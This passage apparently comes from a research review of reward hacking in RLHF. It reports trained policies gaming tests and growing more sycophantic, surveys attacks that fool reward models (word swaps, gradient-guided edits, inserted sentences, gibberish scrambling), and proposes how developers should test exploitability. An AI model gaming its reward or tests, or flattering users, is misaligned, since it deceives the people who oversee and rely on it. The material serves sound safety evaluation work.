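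Tokens can be counted without a judge, but GPT-4 identified the cases of gaming and GPT-4o judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The win rates were not very sensitive to gaming. The policy trained with the original reward model gamed the tests about 15 times as often as the policy before RLHF, yet GPT-4o preferred it in 56.8% of comparisons. It also solved more problems on held-out tests (37.1% against 31.6%), so it may have deserved some of those wins. But when retraining cut gaming by 24.6 points, the win rate rose by only 1.6 points.

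Exploits also spread between tasks. In another of their experiments, training a Hacker only on coding raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. A developer who retested only the task where the problem appeared could therefore miss exploits in other tasks.

### Attacks outside the retraining data

A reward model can become robust to one attack and stay vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this for search systems and reward models, both of which score text. Most of their attacks start with an answer that the benchmark marks as worse and edit it until it outscores the better one. These tests use the original labels to determine success, so they need no model judge, although an edit could occasionally improve the answer.

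The reward models in the table had 3 billion parameters. For the first three attacks, Tamber and colleagues edited three worse answers to each of 100 prompts in up to 512 steps. For the fourth, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted any rise in the score as a success.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Trained on inserted sentences | Combined training |
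|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to characters and words | 93.3% | 73.7% | 85.0% | 62.7% |
| Swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 64.7% |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 2.04% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Combined training, which used several kinds of attack at once, helped against all four attacks, but by very different amounts. Inserted sentences almost stopped working, while plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed more edits (an average of 83 steps, up from 49). Average accuracy on ordinary preference tests hardly changed, going from 63.3% to 62.9%.

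Better ordinary training did not guarantee robustness. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three Skywork reward models of different sizes, all trained on 26 million preference pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally more robust than both the 1-billion and 8-billion versions.

These success rates do not measure exploitability, because the edits have no KL limit and RLHF might never reach an answer full of misspellings and swapped words. Plausible word swaps are more worrying because the results tend to be readable.

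Tamber and colleagues ran RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter policy. With the medium-strength version of combined training, the policy won 46% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 40% to 43%, depending on the KL penalty, and tied the rest. It also tended to stay closer to its starting point. They reasonably interpret this as a sign that the reward model was harder to exploit, but the evidence that the answers were better comes entirely from one model judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

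### Why the results differ

The papers count different things as exploits. Copied prompts and gibberish are obvious failures, but opening with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. An attack designed to find terrible answers could fail even if the reward model still encourages formulaic ones. Bukharin and colleagues considered excessive formatting a minor quirk, but Baldo and colleagues might have penalised it.

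The result also depends on how long the search runs. If retraining lets a policy train for twice as long before its answers get worse, the retrained reward model can pass a short test but fail a longer one. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, because retraining may have delayed exploitation in both.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much the attack budget matters. In its attack, a fixed scrambling of tokens turns the policy's answers into nonsense before the reward model scores them. The share of these answers that scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts rose from 1.1% before training to 100% by the end. Tamber and colleagues found a related problem with a search model, where adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack success rate far more when the attack budget was small than when it was large.

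Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, while Adv-RM needed two rounds before its attack failed, and Wolf and colleagues saw most of their improvement by the third round. More rounds might have helped with the counselling policy. The amount of corrective data may also matter. The new pairs made up a third of the counselling reward model's training data, and Bukharin and colleagues found that too many similar examples made policies worse. Neither possibility has been tested directly.

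Accuracy cannot explain the difference. It rose by 0.7 points where retraining seemed to work and by 0.1 points where it did not, and both changes are too small to be informative.

### What a report of falling exploitability would contain

A convincing report would describe a new attack on each round's reward model. At least one attacker should search deliberately for errors, and at least one should be an ordinary policy trained for a long time with a light KL penalty. The report should also include the same attacks on the first reward model, because if an attacker cannot exploit even that one, its failure against a later one is weak evidence that the later one is robust.

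The report should state the KL and compute budgets and keep both the same from round to round. It could give the largest overstatement found within, say, 5, 20 and 50 nats of a fixed reference policy. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend stating the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. The number of runs matters especially because exploitability depends on the worst case, and ten attackers will usually find a larger maximum than three, even if the reward model has not changed.

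Starting attackers from several language models would make the search depend less on what any one of them tends to write. If one model uses an exploit in one answer out of 1,000 and another in one out of a million, an attacker that starts from the second might never find it. The report should give results for each starting model separately, and measure each attacker's KL divergence from its own starting model as well as from the common reference.

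Old exploits need retesting because a reward model can lose an earlier correction when it trains on new data. Retesting takes little work if the developer has kept the answers that used those exploits. Beigi and colleagues kept a store of past exploits for the Auditor to train on. When they cut the store from 1,000 answers to 250, the final rate of gaming rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. That result concerns the Auditor, but a reward model could forget in the same way.

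Every saved reward model should also score every saved policy. The table below uses invented numbers to show why. Each entry is the overstatement, on a common scale and within the same KL budget.

| Attacking policy | First reward model | Second reward model | Third reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the first | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Trained against the second | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Trained against the third | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

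The largest value in each column is the best available lower bound on that reward model's exploitability, and it barely changes with retraining (4.0, 3.8 and 3.9). The overstatement in the first row falls from 4.0 to 0.3, but that row covers only the first attacker. Retraining fixed each exploit after an attacker had found it, and the next attacker found another of almost the same size. The bottom row also shows that the last exploit had been available from the start, as had the ring attack on KataGo.

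Detecting any of these overstatements requires a trustworthy measure of the true reward, so the report needs labels from people or checks that had no part in training the reward model. Most of this labelling and checking should go to the highest-scoring answers. Among the very high-scoring coding answers that Beigi and colleagues plotted, 303 were exploits and only 2 were genuine. For the sycophancy task, 74 were exploits and 32 were genuine. The report should also include random samples, because they show how common an exploit is in normal use.

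The extra computing would be considerable but not prohibitive. In the Adv-RM experiments, training one attacker took about 192 hours of computing on A100 processors, and a conventional round of RLHF, including the reward model, took 224. Training two kinds of attacker from three starting points each would therefore take about 1,150 hours per round, roughly five times as much as the round itself, not including labelling.
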